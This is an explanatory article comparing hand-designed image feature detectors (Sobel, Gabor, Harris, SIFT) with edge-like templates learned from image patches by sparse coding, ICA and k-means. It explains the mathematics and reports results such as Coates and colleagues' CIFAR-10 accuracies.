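# Learned and hand-designed detectors of edges, strokes and corners in small image patches

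## Image patches, prototypes and the detectors designed by hand

In computer vision, a local feature detector is a small calculation that a program repeats across an image to find places where the brightness changes in a useful way, such as the border between a dark and a bright region, the stroke of a pen or the corner of a window. For decades engineers designed these detectors by hand. Researchers have since trained many systems on small squares of pixels without giving them any description of an edge, and some of the learned templates still look like the engineers' edge detectors. Whether such a system has rediscovered the engineers' designs, and how much one can conclude about it from its templates, depends on what "looks like" means, because hand-designed detectors differ in kind. Some are grids of weights that one can print next to a learned template and compare, while others are procedures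 that can't be printed as a picture.

### Patches, filters and prototypes

A patch is a small square of pixels cut from an image, typically 3 to 16 pixels on a side. A 3 by 3 greyscale patch is a list of nine brightness values, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space. A 16 by 16 patch is a point in 256 dimensions.

A filter is a grid of weights of the same size as the patch. To apply it, a program multiplies each pixel by the weight at the same position and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response, a single number. Convolution is the same operation at every position of an image, with the filter sliding along pixel by pixel. (Strictly, convolution first turns the filter by 180 degrees, which for an edge filter changes only the sign of the response.)

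The Sobel kernel, a classic edge filter, shows the arithmetic:

```
Sobel kernel      patch A      patch B
-1   0   1        0  0  1      0  0  0
-2   0   2        0  0  1      0  0  0
-1   0   1        0  0  1      1  1  1
```

Patch A contains a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. The kernel multiplies the bright column by the weights 1, 2 and 1, giving a response of 4. Patch B contains a horizontal edge. The kernel multiplies its bright row by −1, 0 and 1, giving a response of 0. The same kernel turned on its side gives 0 for patch A and 4 for patch B. Both kernels give 0 for a patch of uniform brightness because their weights add up to zero.

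A single response can't distinguish a change in orientation from a change in contrast, though. If the bright column of patch A has the value 0.5 instead of 1, the response drops to 2, while a full-contrast diagonal edge (rows 0,0,0, then 0,0,1, then 0,1,1) gives 3. A program with only this filter would rank the diagonal edge above the faint vertical one.

A prototype is a stored example or template that a program compares with a patch. The usual measure is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. A prototype can be a real patch from the training images, a drawing by an engineer, or the product of a learning algorithm such as k-means clustering. To run k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters and some starting prototypes. The algorithm then assigns every patch to the nearest prototype, replaces each prototype with the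 mean of its assigned patches, called the centroid, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) write the goal as minimizing the sum of ‖xᵢ − d‖² over all patches, where xᵢ is a patch and d is the centroid of its cluster. Neither step can increase that sum, but the algorithm may stop before reaching the smallest possible value.

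### When the nearest prototype is also the strongest filter

Filters and prototypes sound like different machinery, since a filter multiplies and a prototype measures distance. The algebra connects them. For one pixel, (xᵢ − pᵢ)² = xᵢ² + pᵢ² − 2xᵢpᵢ. Summing over all the pixels gives

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖p‖² − 2 x·p

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the patch as a vector, and x·p is the response of a filter whose weights are the prototype p. For a given patch, ‖x‖² is the same for every prototype. If the prototypes also all have the same length, only x·p varies, so the nearest prototype is the one whose filter gives the largest response. When patches and prototypes all have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 x·p.

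The Sobel kernel can serve as a prototype in this way. If we subtract the mean from patch A and scale both patch and kernel to length 1, the response is 4/√24, about 0.82, and the squared distance is 0.37. Patch B gives a response of 0 and a squared distance of 2. Reversing the contrast of patch A, so that the bright side is on the left, changes the response to −0.82 and the squared distance to 3.63. By the distance rule, a reversed edge is therefore a worse match than an edge at right angles. But an engineer who takes the absolute value of the filter response counts the reversed edge as a full detection. Both programs use the same template, so we can't tell from a picture of it which rule applies.

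It also matters that the prototypes have equal length. Suppose one prototype is p and another is 3p, the same pattern at three times the contrast. For a patch identical to p, the distance rule picks p, but 3p gives the larger response. Subtracting ‖p‖²/2 from each prototype's response corrects this, and the nearest-prototype rule becomes a set of filters, each with a constant offset. K-means centroids generally need this correction even if every training patch has length 1, because the mean of several different unit-length patches is always shorter than 1. Centroids of more varied clusters are shorter and blurrier.

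### Centring, contrast and whitening

Most systems alter the patches before learning from them. Centring subtracts a patch's mean brightness from every pixel. Mairal and colleagues consider this safe for work on edges, which depend on changes in brightness rather than its overall level. Contrast normalisation then divides the patch by its length as a vector. In patches of clear sky, which contain little except camera noise after centring, this division amplifies the noise to full contrast. A common fix is to divide by the larger of the length and a small constant.

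Whitening goes further. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so their values rise and fall together from patch to patch. The covariance matrix Σ records how strongly each pair of pixels does so. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes these correlations and gives every direction in patch space the same variance. It starts from the factorisation Σ = U S² Uᵀ, in which the columns of U are the principal components of the patches (patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated) and S holds the standard deviation along each. Every patch x then becomes

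x → U S⁻¹ Uᵀ x

Read from right to left, this formula splits the patch into its components, divides each by its standard deviation and converts the result back to pixels. The new covariance is U S⁻¹ S² S⁻¹ Uᵀ, which is the identity matrix. Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero would produce very large values, so programs set components whose variance is below a small threshold to zero.

Two pixels, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, illustrate the effect of whitening. The pattern "both brighter together" has variance 1.9, and the pattern "one brighter, the other darker" has variance 0.1. Whitening divides each pattern by its standard deviation, 1.38 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so the second grows by a factor of about 4.4 relative to the first. Mairal and colleagues observe that in whole images, whitening amplifies high spatial frequencies, weakens low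 ones and leaves sharper edges.

Whitening complicates any comparison by eye. If W = U S⁻¹ Uᵀ is the whitening matrix, a template p learned from whitened patches responds to an original patch x with p·(Wx), which equals (Wp)·x because W is symmetric. On the original pixels, the system therefore behaves like the filter Wp, which looks different from p. Someone comparing learned templates with a hand-designed filter has to decide whether to print p or Wp.

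### Oriented edges in the visual cortex

Much of the interest in oriented edges goes back to recordings from the brains of cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first showed the cats round light and dark spots, but the cells of the visual cortex did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had been recording from one cell for hours in 1958 when they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the straight edge of the glass slide, not to the dot. They published their first account in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959).

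Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) published a fuller study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, which described 303 cells from forty cats and classed 233 of them as "simple". A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects its firing. In a simple cell, the field consists of excitatory regions, where light raises the firing rate, and inhibitory regions, where light lowers it, side by side with straight boundaries between them. The effects of light add within a region and cancel between opposite regions, so diffuse light over the whole field has little or no effect. This nearly describes a filter whose positive and negative weights sum to zero. Cells earlier in the visual pathway have round fields with a centre and a surround, and respond about equally to a bar at any angle.

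Simple cells were highly sensitive to orientation. In those with a narrow central region, turning a slit of light 5 to 10 degrees away from the best angle usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. "Edge detector" is a loose name for simple cells, because only 17 of the 116 that Hubel and Wiesel sorted by field layout had the two-region layout for which a light–dark border is the best stimulus. Another 78 had a narrow centre with a flank on each side, which suits a bright or dark line, and 21 had a broad centre between two concentrated flanks. Hubel and Wiesel studied the remaining 117 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and did not sort them.

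The other 70 cells in the sample were "complex". They also preferred a particular orientation, but the exact position of the stimulus mattered far less. One cell responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across. A single grid of weights can't do this, because moving a line from a positive to a negative weight reverses the response. The distinction between simple and complex cells is also relevant to the design of SIFT.

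### Gaussian derivatives and Gabor filters

The plainest recipe for finding edges, as Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, put it, is to convolve the image with a derivative filter and apply a threshold to the result. A derivative of raw pixels mostly picks up noise, so the engineer blurs the image first with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped function

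g(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

The width σ sets the amount of blur. Blurring and differentiating are both linear, so a single filter can do both. This filter is the derivative of the Gaussian, ∂g/∂x = −(x/σ²) g(x, y). It has a positive lobe on one side of a vertical line and a negative lobe on the other. The Sobel kernel is a small whole-number version of it, a smoothing column (1, 2, 1) multiplied by a difference row (−1, 0, 1).

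For an edge at another angle φ, the filter is cos φ · ∂g/∂x + sin φ · ∂g/∂y. Two convolutions, with responses Rₓ and R_y, are therefore enough to compute the response at every orientation. The largest response is the gradient magnitude, √(Rₓ² + R_y²), and it occurs at the gradient orientation, whose tangent is R_y/Rₓ.

A round filter of this type has broad tuning. The response falls off as the cosine of the angle, so an edge 10 degrees away from the best orientation still produces 98% of the maximum. That is far from the sharp tuning in the cat, although a firing threshold in the cells may account for part of the gap. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, works with a more general family:

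σᵐ ∂ᵐ/∂φᵐ g(x; Σ)

The matrix Σ, which was the covariance of pixels in whitening, here describes the shape of the Gaussian and allows it to stretch along the edge. The operator ∂ᵐ/∂φᵐ takes m derivatives in the direction φ. Setting m = 1 gives an edge filter, and m = 2 gives a line filter, which has a centre strip between two flanks of the opposite sign. The factor σᵐ keeps responses comparable between fine and coarse scales. A more elongated Gaussian gives sharper tuning, and Lindeberg derives the exact relation.

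Gabor filters reach a similar shape from another direction. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, who place fixed Gabor filters in front of small neural networks, use the formula

G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)) · cos((2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ)

The exponential is a Gaussian window, and the cosine is a wave multiplied by it. The wave runs in the direction given by the orientation θ, and its stripes are at right angles to that direction. The wavelength λ is the combined width in pixels of one bright and one dark stripe. The window's width σ determines how many stripes are visible before they fade out, and A only scales the response.

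The phase φ shifts the wave within the window. With φ = 0, a bright stripe lies in the middle of the window between two dark ones, and the filter responds to lines. With φ = π/2, the cosine becomes a sine, the boundary between a bright and a dark stripe lies in the middle, and the filter responds to edges. The line filter also responds slightly to uniform light because its weights do not sum exactly to zero, while the edge filter's weights do. For σ = 2.201 and λ = 5.66, one of the settings that Morita and Okuno use, the line filter's total weight is about 5% of that of the Gaussian window alone. Mairal and colleagues give the window separate widths along and across the stripes, which permits elongated filters here too.

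At these settings the window's σ is about 0.39 of a wavelength, so very few stripes survive. If the wavelength is long compared with the window, sin(2πx/λ) is close to 2πx/λ across the window, and the Gabor edge filter becomes x times a Gaussian, which is the first Gaussian derivative up to a constant. At 0.39 the Gabor filter still has an extra stripe on each side, about a quarter as strong as the main lobes. On a noisy learned template a few pixels wide, nobody could reliably tell the two filters apart by eye. Papers often use "Gabor-like" to mean only "a localised pattern with an orientation".

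Mairal and colleagues recount that in 1985 John Daugman showed that linear models of the responses of cells in the visual cortex can produce filters that a two-dimensional Gabor function approximates well. He also proved that Gabor filters reach the theoretical limit on how precisely a filter can pin down both the position and the spatial frequency of a pattern at once. According to Lindeberg, the Gabor function has since become the most common model of simple cells, but he regards the Gaussian derivative as better founded because it follows from symmetry requirements on how images change. Both functions fit many cells. A learned template that resembles either one is not strong evidence that the learning process resembles the one in the brain, and Mairal and colleagues caution against that inference.

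Engineers rarely use a single Gabor filter. They build a filter bank, a fixed set that covers several orientations and often several wavelengths and phases, and apply every filter at every position. Yuille and Kersten mention two traditional uses, sorting textures and matching points between images from two cameras.

### Corners by formula

The best-known hand-designed corner detector finds corners without adding an L-shaped template to the bank of stripes. Harris and Stephens (1988), in *A Combined Corner and Edge Detector*, wanted points that a computer could follow through a film from a moving camera. A point on a straight edge does not work for this because the patch around it looks the same a little further along the edge.

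Their detector turns this observation into a measurement. Take a small window, shift it by (x, y), and add up the squared changes in brightness. Over a flat area every shift changes little. Over an edge, a shift along the edge changes little and a shift across it changes a lot. At a corner every shift changes a lot. For small shifts the sum has the form

E(x, y) = Ax² + 2Cxy + By²

where A is the average of the squared horizontal gradient over the window, B the average of the squared vertical gradient, and C the average of their product. Harris and Stephens compute the gradients with the mask (−1, 0, 1) and weight the averages with a Gaussian, so that pixels near the middle count for more. The three numbers form a 2 by 2 matrix M with rows (A, C) and (C, B). Its two eigenvalues α and β measure how fast E grows in the direction of greatest change and in the direction of least change. Two small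 eigenvalues mean a flat area, one large and one small an edge, and two large ones a corner.

To avoid calculating eigenvalues at every pixel, the detector uses their product, which is the determinant AB − C², and their sum, which is the trace A + B:

R = αβ − k(α + β)²

On a perfect vertical edge, B and C are zero, so β is zero and R = −kα², which is negative. When both eigenvalues equal a, R = a²(1 − 4k), which is positive for any k below 1/4. With k = 0.05, a typical choice, R stays positive as long as the larger eigenvalue is less than about 18 times the smaller. The program marks a corner wherever R is positive and higher than at the eight neighbouring pixels.

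Rotating the image does not change the eigenvalues, so one formula detects corners of every orientation. It also responds to things that are not corners, such as an isolated dot or a bush full of twigs, because they too have strong gradients in all directions. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) makes the same point about corner detectors in general. A learned prototype in the shape of an L is much more specific because it matches a corner with one orientation, one contrast and roughly one position in the patch. The name "corner detector" fairly describes where both respond on a drawing of a house, but it is misleading about almost everything else.

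### SIFT, step by step

SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform) finds distinctive points in an image, called keypoints, and describes the patch around each so that a computer can find the same point in another photograph. Lowe reports that a 500 by 500 pixel image typically yields about 2,000 keypoints.

The search begins with a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image. Subtracting each copy from the next more blurred one gives a difference of Gaussians,

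D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

where L(x, y, σ) is the image after a blur of width σ, and k is 2 to the power 1/3, or about 1.26, so that three steps double the blur. As a filter, a difference of Gaussians is round, with a centre and a surround of opposite sign. It responds to blobs of a size that matches σ and has no preferred orientation. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value is higher than those of all its 26 neighbours, or lower than all of them: eight in the same difference image and nine each in the ones above and below. The level at which this happens gives the keypoint its scale.

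Many candidates are unreliable. After fitting a smooth surface to locate each peak more exactly, SIFT discards those with a value below 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It then discards those that lie along an edge, using a test that Lowe borrowed from Harris and Stephens and applied to the second derivatives of D. It keeps a candidate only if the larger curvature is less than ten times the smaller. In the notation for corners, this condition is R > 0 with k = 10/121. In one example image, the contrast test reduced 832 candidates to 729, and the edge test reduced those to 536.

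The program next finds the keypoint's dominant orientation. It calculates the gradient magnitude and orientation at every pixel around the keypoint and builds a histogram of the orientations, with 36 bins of 10 degrees each. Strong gradients and gradients near the centre count for more. The highest peak becomes the keypoint's orientation, and any other peak at least 80% as high produces another keypoint at the same place. All later measurements are relative to this orientation, so the description stays the same when the photograph rotates.

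The SIFT descriptor summarises a 16 by 16 grid of gradient samples. SIFT divides the grid into 4 by 4 cells of 4 by 4 samples each. In each cell, it adds up the gradient magnitudes in eight orientation bins, 45 degrees apart, so the descriptor has 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. SIFT uses a Gaussian to give samples near the middle of the grid more weight and splits each sample's contribution between neighbouring bins and cells, so that a small movement never causes an abrupt change in the numbers.

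The program ends with two adjustments for lighting. The first scales the 128 numbers to length 1, which cancels the effect of multiplying every pixel's brightness by a constant. Adding a constant to every pixel needs no correction, because it doesn't change the gradients. Glare and the angle of the light are harder to correct for because they enlarge some gradients much more than others, though they rarely change a gradient's direction. The second adjustment therefore clips every number at 0.2 and scales the list to length 1 again, which gives less weight to the largest gradients and more to the distribution of orientations.

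Lowe considered storing the patch itself and comparing pixels, but rejected this because a slight change of viewpoint shifts the pixels and spoils the match. His alternative was inspired by the complex cells of the visual cortex and drew on experiments in which Edelman, Intrator and Poggio tried to recognise computer models of objects after a rotation of 20 degrees in depth. Recognition rose from 35% correct when gradients were compared position by position to 94% when they were allowed to shift, as complex cells seem to do. SIFT gets this tolerance by collecting the gradients in each cell of the patch into a histogram, so a gradient can move by up to four samples and still count towards the same histogram.

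### What "resembles SIFT" can mean

A learned template and a Gabor filter are both grids of pixel weights, so a researcher can subtract one from the other, or fit the Gabor formula to the template and measure the error. SIFT doesn't allow this kind of comparison. Its 128 numbers are gradient totals over cells, and many different patches have the same totals because rearranging the gradients within a cell doesn't change them. SIFT is also nonlinear, unlike a filter bank, so the descriptor of the sum of two patches is not the sum of their descriptors.

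SIFT can be broken into stages that resemble parts of a learned system. Each of its eight orientation bins behaves somewhat like a derivative filter at that angle with negative responses set to zero, although such a filter responds to gradients up to 90 degrees away and a SIFT bin takes contributions only up to 45 degrees away. SIFT then sums the responses over cells, and scales and clips the results. A system that has learned oriented edge templates therefore has something like the front end of SIFT. To find out whether it resembles SIFT as a whole, someone would have to check whether it also pools responses over neighbouring positions and normalises them, or test directly how much its output changes when the patch moves by a few pixels, because the templates do not show this.

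SIFT does use prototypes in its last step, which matches a new keypoint to the stored descriptor at the smallest Euclidean distance. All descriptors have length 1, so by the identity from earlier, the nearest one also has the largest dot product. These prototypes are vectors of 128 orientation totals rather than pixel values.

### What a designer fixes and a learner has to find

A Gabor filter is a wave under a Gaussian window, so its designer has only seven numbers to choose: orientation, wavelength, phase, width, strength and the two coordinates of the centre. A learning algorithm that works on 16 by 16 patches has to set 256 weights for each template, with no instruction to make them wave-like. If its templates still end up close to Gabor filters, that needs explaining, because such filters are a tiny fraction of the possible templates. The same resemblance means very little on a 3 by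 3 patch, where centring leaves eight free numbers and a formula with seven adjustable ones can come close to a great many patterns.

A designer can also set a filter's orientation directly, by stepping θ in the formula through 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Lindeberg derives his filters from the requirement that they behave consistently when the image changes scale or the viewing angle tilts a surface. K-means does not account for rotation, so it needs a separate centroid for every combination of orientation, contrast direction and position within the patch. Four orientations, two contrast directions and five positions already require 40 centroids. A bank of four edge filters covers the same combinations, because convolution applies each filter at every position and the sign of the response gives the contrast direction. The distribution of the centroids also depends on the training images, so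 photographs of a city with many upright walls may well yield more vertical templates than photographs of a forest floor.

Designers also choose what counts as a good filter. Daugman's criterion, joint precision in position and frequency, does not refer to any particular images. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, objected that an image code's efficiency can be judged only relative to the images it is likely to be used on. On that view, a Gabor filter could be optimal by Daugman's criterion and still not suit photographs of trees and rocks. Finding out requires examining such photographs, which a learning algorithm does during training.

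Hand-designed detectors can also be partly tuned on data. Lowe worked out the structure of SIFT by reasoning but chose many of its parameters by experiment. He chose the number of blur levels by testing on 32 images that he rotated, rescaled and added noise to. He chose the 4 by 4 grid with eight orientations by testing against a database of 40,000 keypoints, where a single histogram did very poorly and grids finer than 4 by 4 could make matching worse. He set the clipping value of 0.2 using photographs of the same objects under different lighting.

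Learning algorithms also carry fixed assumptions. The user of k-means chooses the patch size, the number of centroids, whether to whiten, and Euclidean distance as the measure of similarity. If a bright vertical line one pixel wide on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, the old and new patches share no bright pixels, and the distance between them is as large as if the line had moved to the far side of the patch. A centroid can cover both positions only by averaging them into a wider, fainter stripe. K-means on raw patches therefore cannot gain the tolerance to shifts that Lowe built into SIFT with his cells, however many patches it trains on, unless someone adds a pooling step afterwards.

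## Patch dictionaries learned without labels

An unsupervised learning algorithm receives image patches without object names, marked outlines or examples of edges. It is trained to meet a numerical goal, such as reconstructing every patch with little error. A neuroscience experiment made edge-like templates famous as a product of such goals. According to Mairal and colleagues, the experiment aimed to connect the statistics of natural images with the properties of cells in the visual cortex, and the method was later adopted in image processing.

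### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, model a patch I as a weighted sum of templates φᵢ. The templates together form the dictionary, and the weights aᵢ change from patch to patch:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

They conjectured that any natural image needs only a few templates out of a large set, so most of the weights should be close to zero. Their program therefore minimises

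E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the first sum runs over the pixels. It is the reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which makes a code more expensive if it spreads its activity over many templates. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and σ is a scale. In the main experiment S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, the code (1, 0) costs log 2, or 0.69, while the code (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length as a vector, costs 0.81. Two other penalties, |x| and −exp(−x²), gave similar results. No part of E refers to orientation or to edges.

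Training alternates between two steps. With the templates fixed, the program finds the weights that minimise E for each patch. With the weights fixed, it changes each template slightly:

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩

Here Î is the reconstructed patch, η is a small step size, and the brackets stand for an average over patches. A template that took part in a reconstruction moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed. The program also keeps adjusting the length of each template so that all the weights have equal variance. Without this adjustment, it could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the templates larger and the weights smaller.

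Olshausen and Field trained 192 templates on 16 by 16 patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The templates started as random numbers and settled after about 400,000 patches. Apart from those for low frequencies, the vast majority were then confined to one part of the patch, with a clear orientation and a limited range of spatial frequencies. That range averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells. The templates averaged 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times in the cells.

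Olshausen and Field used artificial images to test whether their algorithm was biased towards Gabor shapes and would learn them from any data. It learned single pixels from images built from a few scattered bright pixels, gratings from images built from gratings that cover the whole patch, and Gabor functions only from images built from Gabor functions. The edge-like templates it learned from photographs therefore reflect something in the photographs.

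Principal components do not pass a comparable test. The first few components of 8 by 8 patches have an orientation and can look like crude edge detectors, but this is not evidence that photographs contain edges. Olshausen and Field point out that noise with the same mix of frequencies as a photograph, but with the positions of the waves scrambled, gives components that look identical, even though scrambling destroys the edges.

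Olshausen and Field first passed the photographs through a filter that multiplies the amplitude at each spatial frequency f by f·exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture. This roughly whitens the images up to a cut-off and suppresses the finest detail. They whitened the images because low frequencies would otherwise dominate the squared error.

### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used independent component analysis (ICA) to learn similar templates without a reconstruction error or an explicit sparsity penalty. Their network multiplies each patch x by a square matrix W whose rows are filters. Training adjusts W so that the outputs u = Wx become statistically independent, so knowing one output provides no information about the others.

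Independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. Infinitely many matrices remove the correlations between pixels. One is the whitening matrix U S⁻¹ Uᵀ, whose rows, for photographs, are tiny spots, each centred on a single pixel with a surround of opposite sign. Another consists of the principal components, each divided by its standard deviation, which are waves that cover the whole patch. Bell and Sejnowski's filters are wider than a pixel but narrower than the patch, and most have an orientation.

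To find them, the program squashes every output with the logistic function yᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ)) and changes W in the direction that spreads the squashed outputs most evenly over their range:

ΔW ∝ (I + (1 − 2y)uᵀ) W

where I is now the identity matrix. This leads to independence only if the squashing function suits the distribution of the components. The logistic function suits distributions with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, which is to say sparse ones. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that their method in effect assumes sparse components. The two experiments are therefore more closely related than their stated goals suggest, and their agreement counts for somewhat less than two unrelated confirmations would.

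The training set was 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. In the conference version of the work, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski sorted the 144 filters roughly by eye into 106 oriented ones, 37 small checkerboards and one that responds to overall brightness. They also measured the filter outputs' kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows as a distribution becomes more peaked and long-tailed. It averaged 10.04 for the ICA filters, 4.5 for the whitening filters and 3.74 for the principal components.

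Bell and Sejnowski whitened their patches first, but they got qualitatively similar filters from unwhitened patches, though training took much longer. Independent outputs are necessarily uncorrelated, so ICA has to learn the whitening itself if the patches are not already whitened. Preprocessing still affected the details. Most of the filters learned from their own photographs were very fine, but on Olshausen's filtered photographs the same algorithm produced localised Gabor-like templates at several scales, much like Olshausen's own.

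### K-means as a feature learner

K-means assigns each patch to a single template, whereas sparse coding and ICA combine many templates to describe it. This makes k-means the simplest test of whether prototypes alone will come to resemble edges. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) describes the clearest small-patch prototype network, which has k-means at its core.

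Their system cuts random patches from unlabelled images, centres them and normalises their contrast. Whitening is optional. K-means then finds K centroids c⁽ᵏ⁾. To describe a new patch x, the system measures its distance zₖ = ‖x − c⁽ᵏ⁾‖ to every centroid and computes

fₖ(x) = max(0, μ(z) − zₖ)

where μ(z) is the mean of the K distances. Coates and colleagues call this the "triangle" encoding. If the distances to four centroids are 2, 3, 4 and 7, the mean is 4 and the features are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Centroids at or beyond the average distance contribute nothing, so roughly half of the features are zero. The older "hard" encoding keeps only the winner and gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which discards the information that the second centroid was almost as close.

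The system applies this encoding at every position of an image, then sums each feature over each of the four quadrants. CIFAR-10, a standard test, consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A 6-by-6-pixel patch fits into such an image at 27 × 27 = 729 positions, so 1,600 centroids produce about 1.17 million numbers. The quadrant sums reduce these to 6,400. The sums also tolerate shifts, which k-means does not, because an edge can move by a dozen pixels and still count towards the same sum. The cells of SIFT work the same way but are much finer. The last stage, a linear classifier, is the only one that uses labels. It gives each of the 6,400 numbers a weight for each class.

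Coates and colleagues also tried three other learners in place of k-means. A Gaussian mixture is a softer form of clustering that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group of patches. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a layer of hidden units, with a penalty that keeps their average activity low. A sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probabilistic network with a similar penalty and hidden units that are either on or off.

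An autoencoder, an RBM, k-means and a Gaussian mixture were each trained on 8-pixel patches from CIFAR-10. With whitening, random samples of the templates from all four consist largely of sharp, localised, oriented patterns, and the k-means centroids look much like the rest. Without whitening, the autoencoder and the RBM still show Gabor-like templates, though less clearly, while the two clustering methods do not give sharp, localised filters. The mixture starts from one round of k-means, so the similarity between those two is unsurprising. Their similarity to the neural networks is more interesting, because the networks had several settings to tune and k-means had only K.

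For the final tests, Coates and colleagues used whitened 6-by-6-pixel patches and 1,600 templates, and also tried k-means with 4,000 templates. Besides CIFAR-10, they used NORB, a set of pictures of toys taken from different viewpoints and in different lighting.

| Learner and encoding | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| K-means, hard | 68.6% | 96.9% |
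| K-means, triangle | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, triangle, 4,000 centroids | 79.6% | 97.2% |

The results in the last row narrowly beat the previous records of 78.9% and 97.13%. Other methods have since surpassed these results. A comparison table from 2014 already lists 88.3% on CIFAR-10 for a deep network trained with labels.

In the table, hard and triangle k-means both use k-means centroids as templates, but the choice of encoding changes accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than nine percentage points. It hardly matters on NORB. Other choices that aren't visible in the templates also had large effects. Moving the patch window in steps of two pixels instead of one lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at least three points, and steps of four lowered it by at least five. Coates and colleagues attribute their high scores mainly to such choices and the large number of features, and less to the learning algorithm.

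Coates and colleagues had to find the best patch size by trial. Patches 6 pixels wide worked best overall, and 12-pixel patches did about as well as the smaller sizes or worse. The researchers suggest that larger patches waste templates on shifted copies of the same edge.

### Blurry centroids and sharp ones

K-means needs whitening to find sharp edges. It groups patches by squared distance, which is a sum of contributions from the principal components. In raw photographs, the components in which brightness changes slowly have by far the largest variance, so they determine which patches count as close. Two patches with the same gentle transition from dark to bright will end up in the same cluster even if their fine lines are in different places, and the fine lines then cancel out in the centroid.

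In the earlier example of two correlated pixels, their shared brightness had variance 1.9 and the difference between them had variance 0.1. Suppose the values follow a bell curve and k-means has two centroids. Splitting the data across a direction with variance v reduces the mean squared distance by 2v/π, which is 1.21 for a split by shared brightness and 0.06 for a split by the difference. The best centroids are therefore (0.78, 0.78) and (−0.78, −0.78). Both are uniform patches, so neither contains the smallest possible edge, a difference between two neighbouring pixels. After whitening, both variances are 1, so either split reduces the mean squared distance by 0.64.

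If the data were Gaussian, whitening would make all directions equivalent for k-means. Photographs are not Gaussian, and whitening leaves the sparse structure that ICA also uses. *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network Derived from Online Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2015) reviews an argument by Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz that k-means on whitened data recovers the ICA directions. The argument assumes that the data are mixtures of independent sparse sources and that there are two centroids per source, one for each sign. Photographs fit this model only approximately, and in practice k-means finds Gabor-like templates with other numbers of centroids too. Pehlevan and Chklovskii's own network, which solves a relaxed version of the k-means problem, also learned Gabor-like filters from 50,000 whitened patches of Olshausen and Field's photographs.

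Part of the sharpness comes from showing the patterns in whitened form. Whitening makes edges look crisper, and because it is linear, averaging a group of whitened patches gives the same result as whitening the average of the original patches. Bell and Sejnowski printed their components both ways. The whitened versions are thin, local and oriented, while the corresponding patterns in ordinary pixels extend across the patch and look like plain edges in a photograph at that size.

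Whitening does not create edges, though. The whitening matrix depends only on the correlations between pixels, and scrambling the phases of a photograph's component waves produces noise with the same correlations. Whitening that noise produces more noise, with no oriented structure for k-means to find. But whoever prepares the data still decides how much faint detail should count, and that choice determines whether k-means learns soft blobs or sharp edges.

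Whitening also affects accuracy. Coates and colleagues found it crucial for the clustering methods, but its effect on the autoencoder and the RBM was ambiguous. The RBM clearly benefited with 100 templates, but not with more.

### Prototypes for measuring similarity

Edge-like templates also appear when the goal is neither to reconstruct patches nor to cluster them. Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, begin with the Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical patches and approaches 0 for very different ones. They train prototypes wₗ with positive weights ηₗ to approximate it for pairs of patches x and y:

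exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) ≈ Σₗ ηₗ exp(−‖x − wₗ‖²/σ²) exp(−‖y − wₗ‖²/σ²)

Two patches count as similar if they are close to the same prototypes. If all patches and prototypes have length 1, each factor on the right depends only on the dot product of patch and prototype, by the identity that links distances to filters. The prototypes then act as filters whose responses pass through an exponential function.

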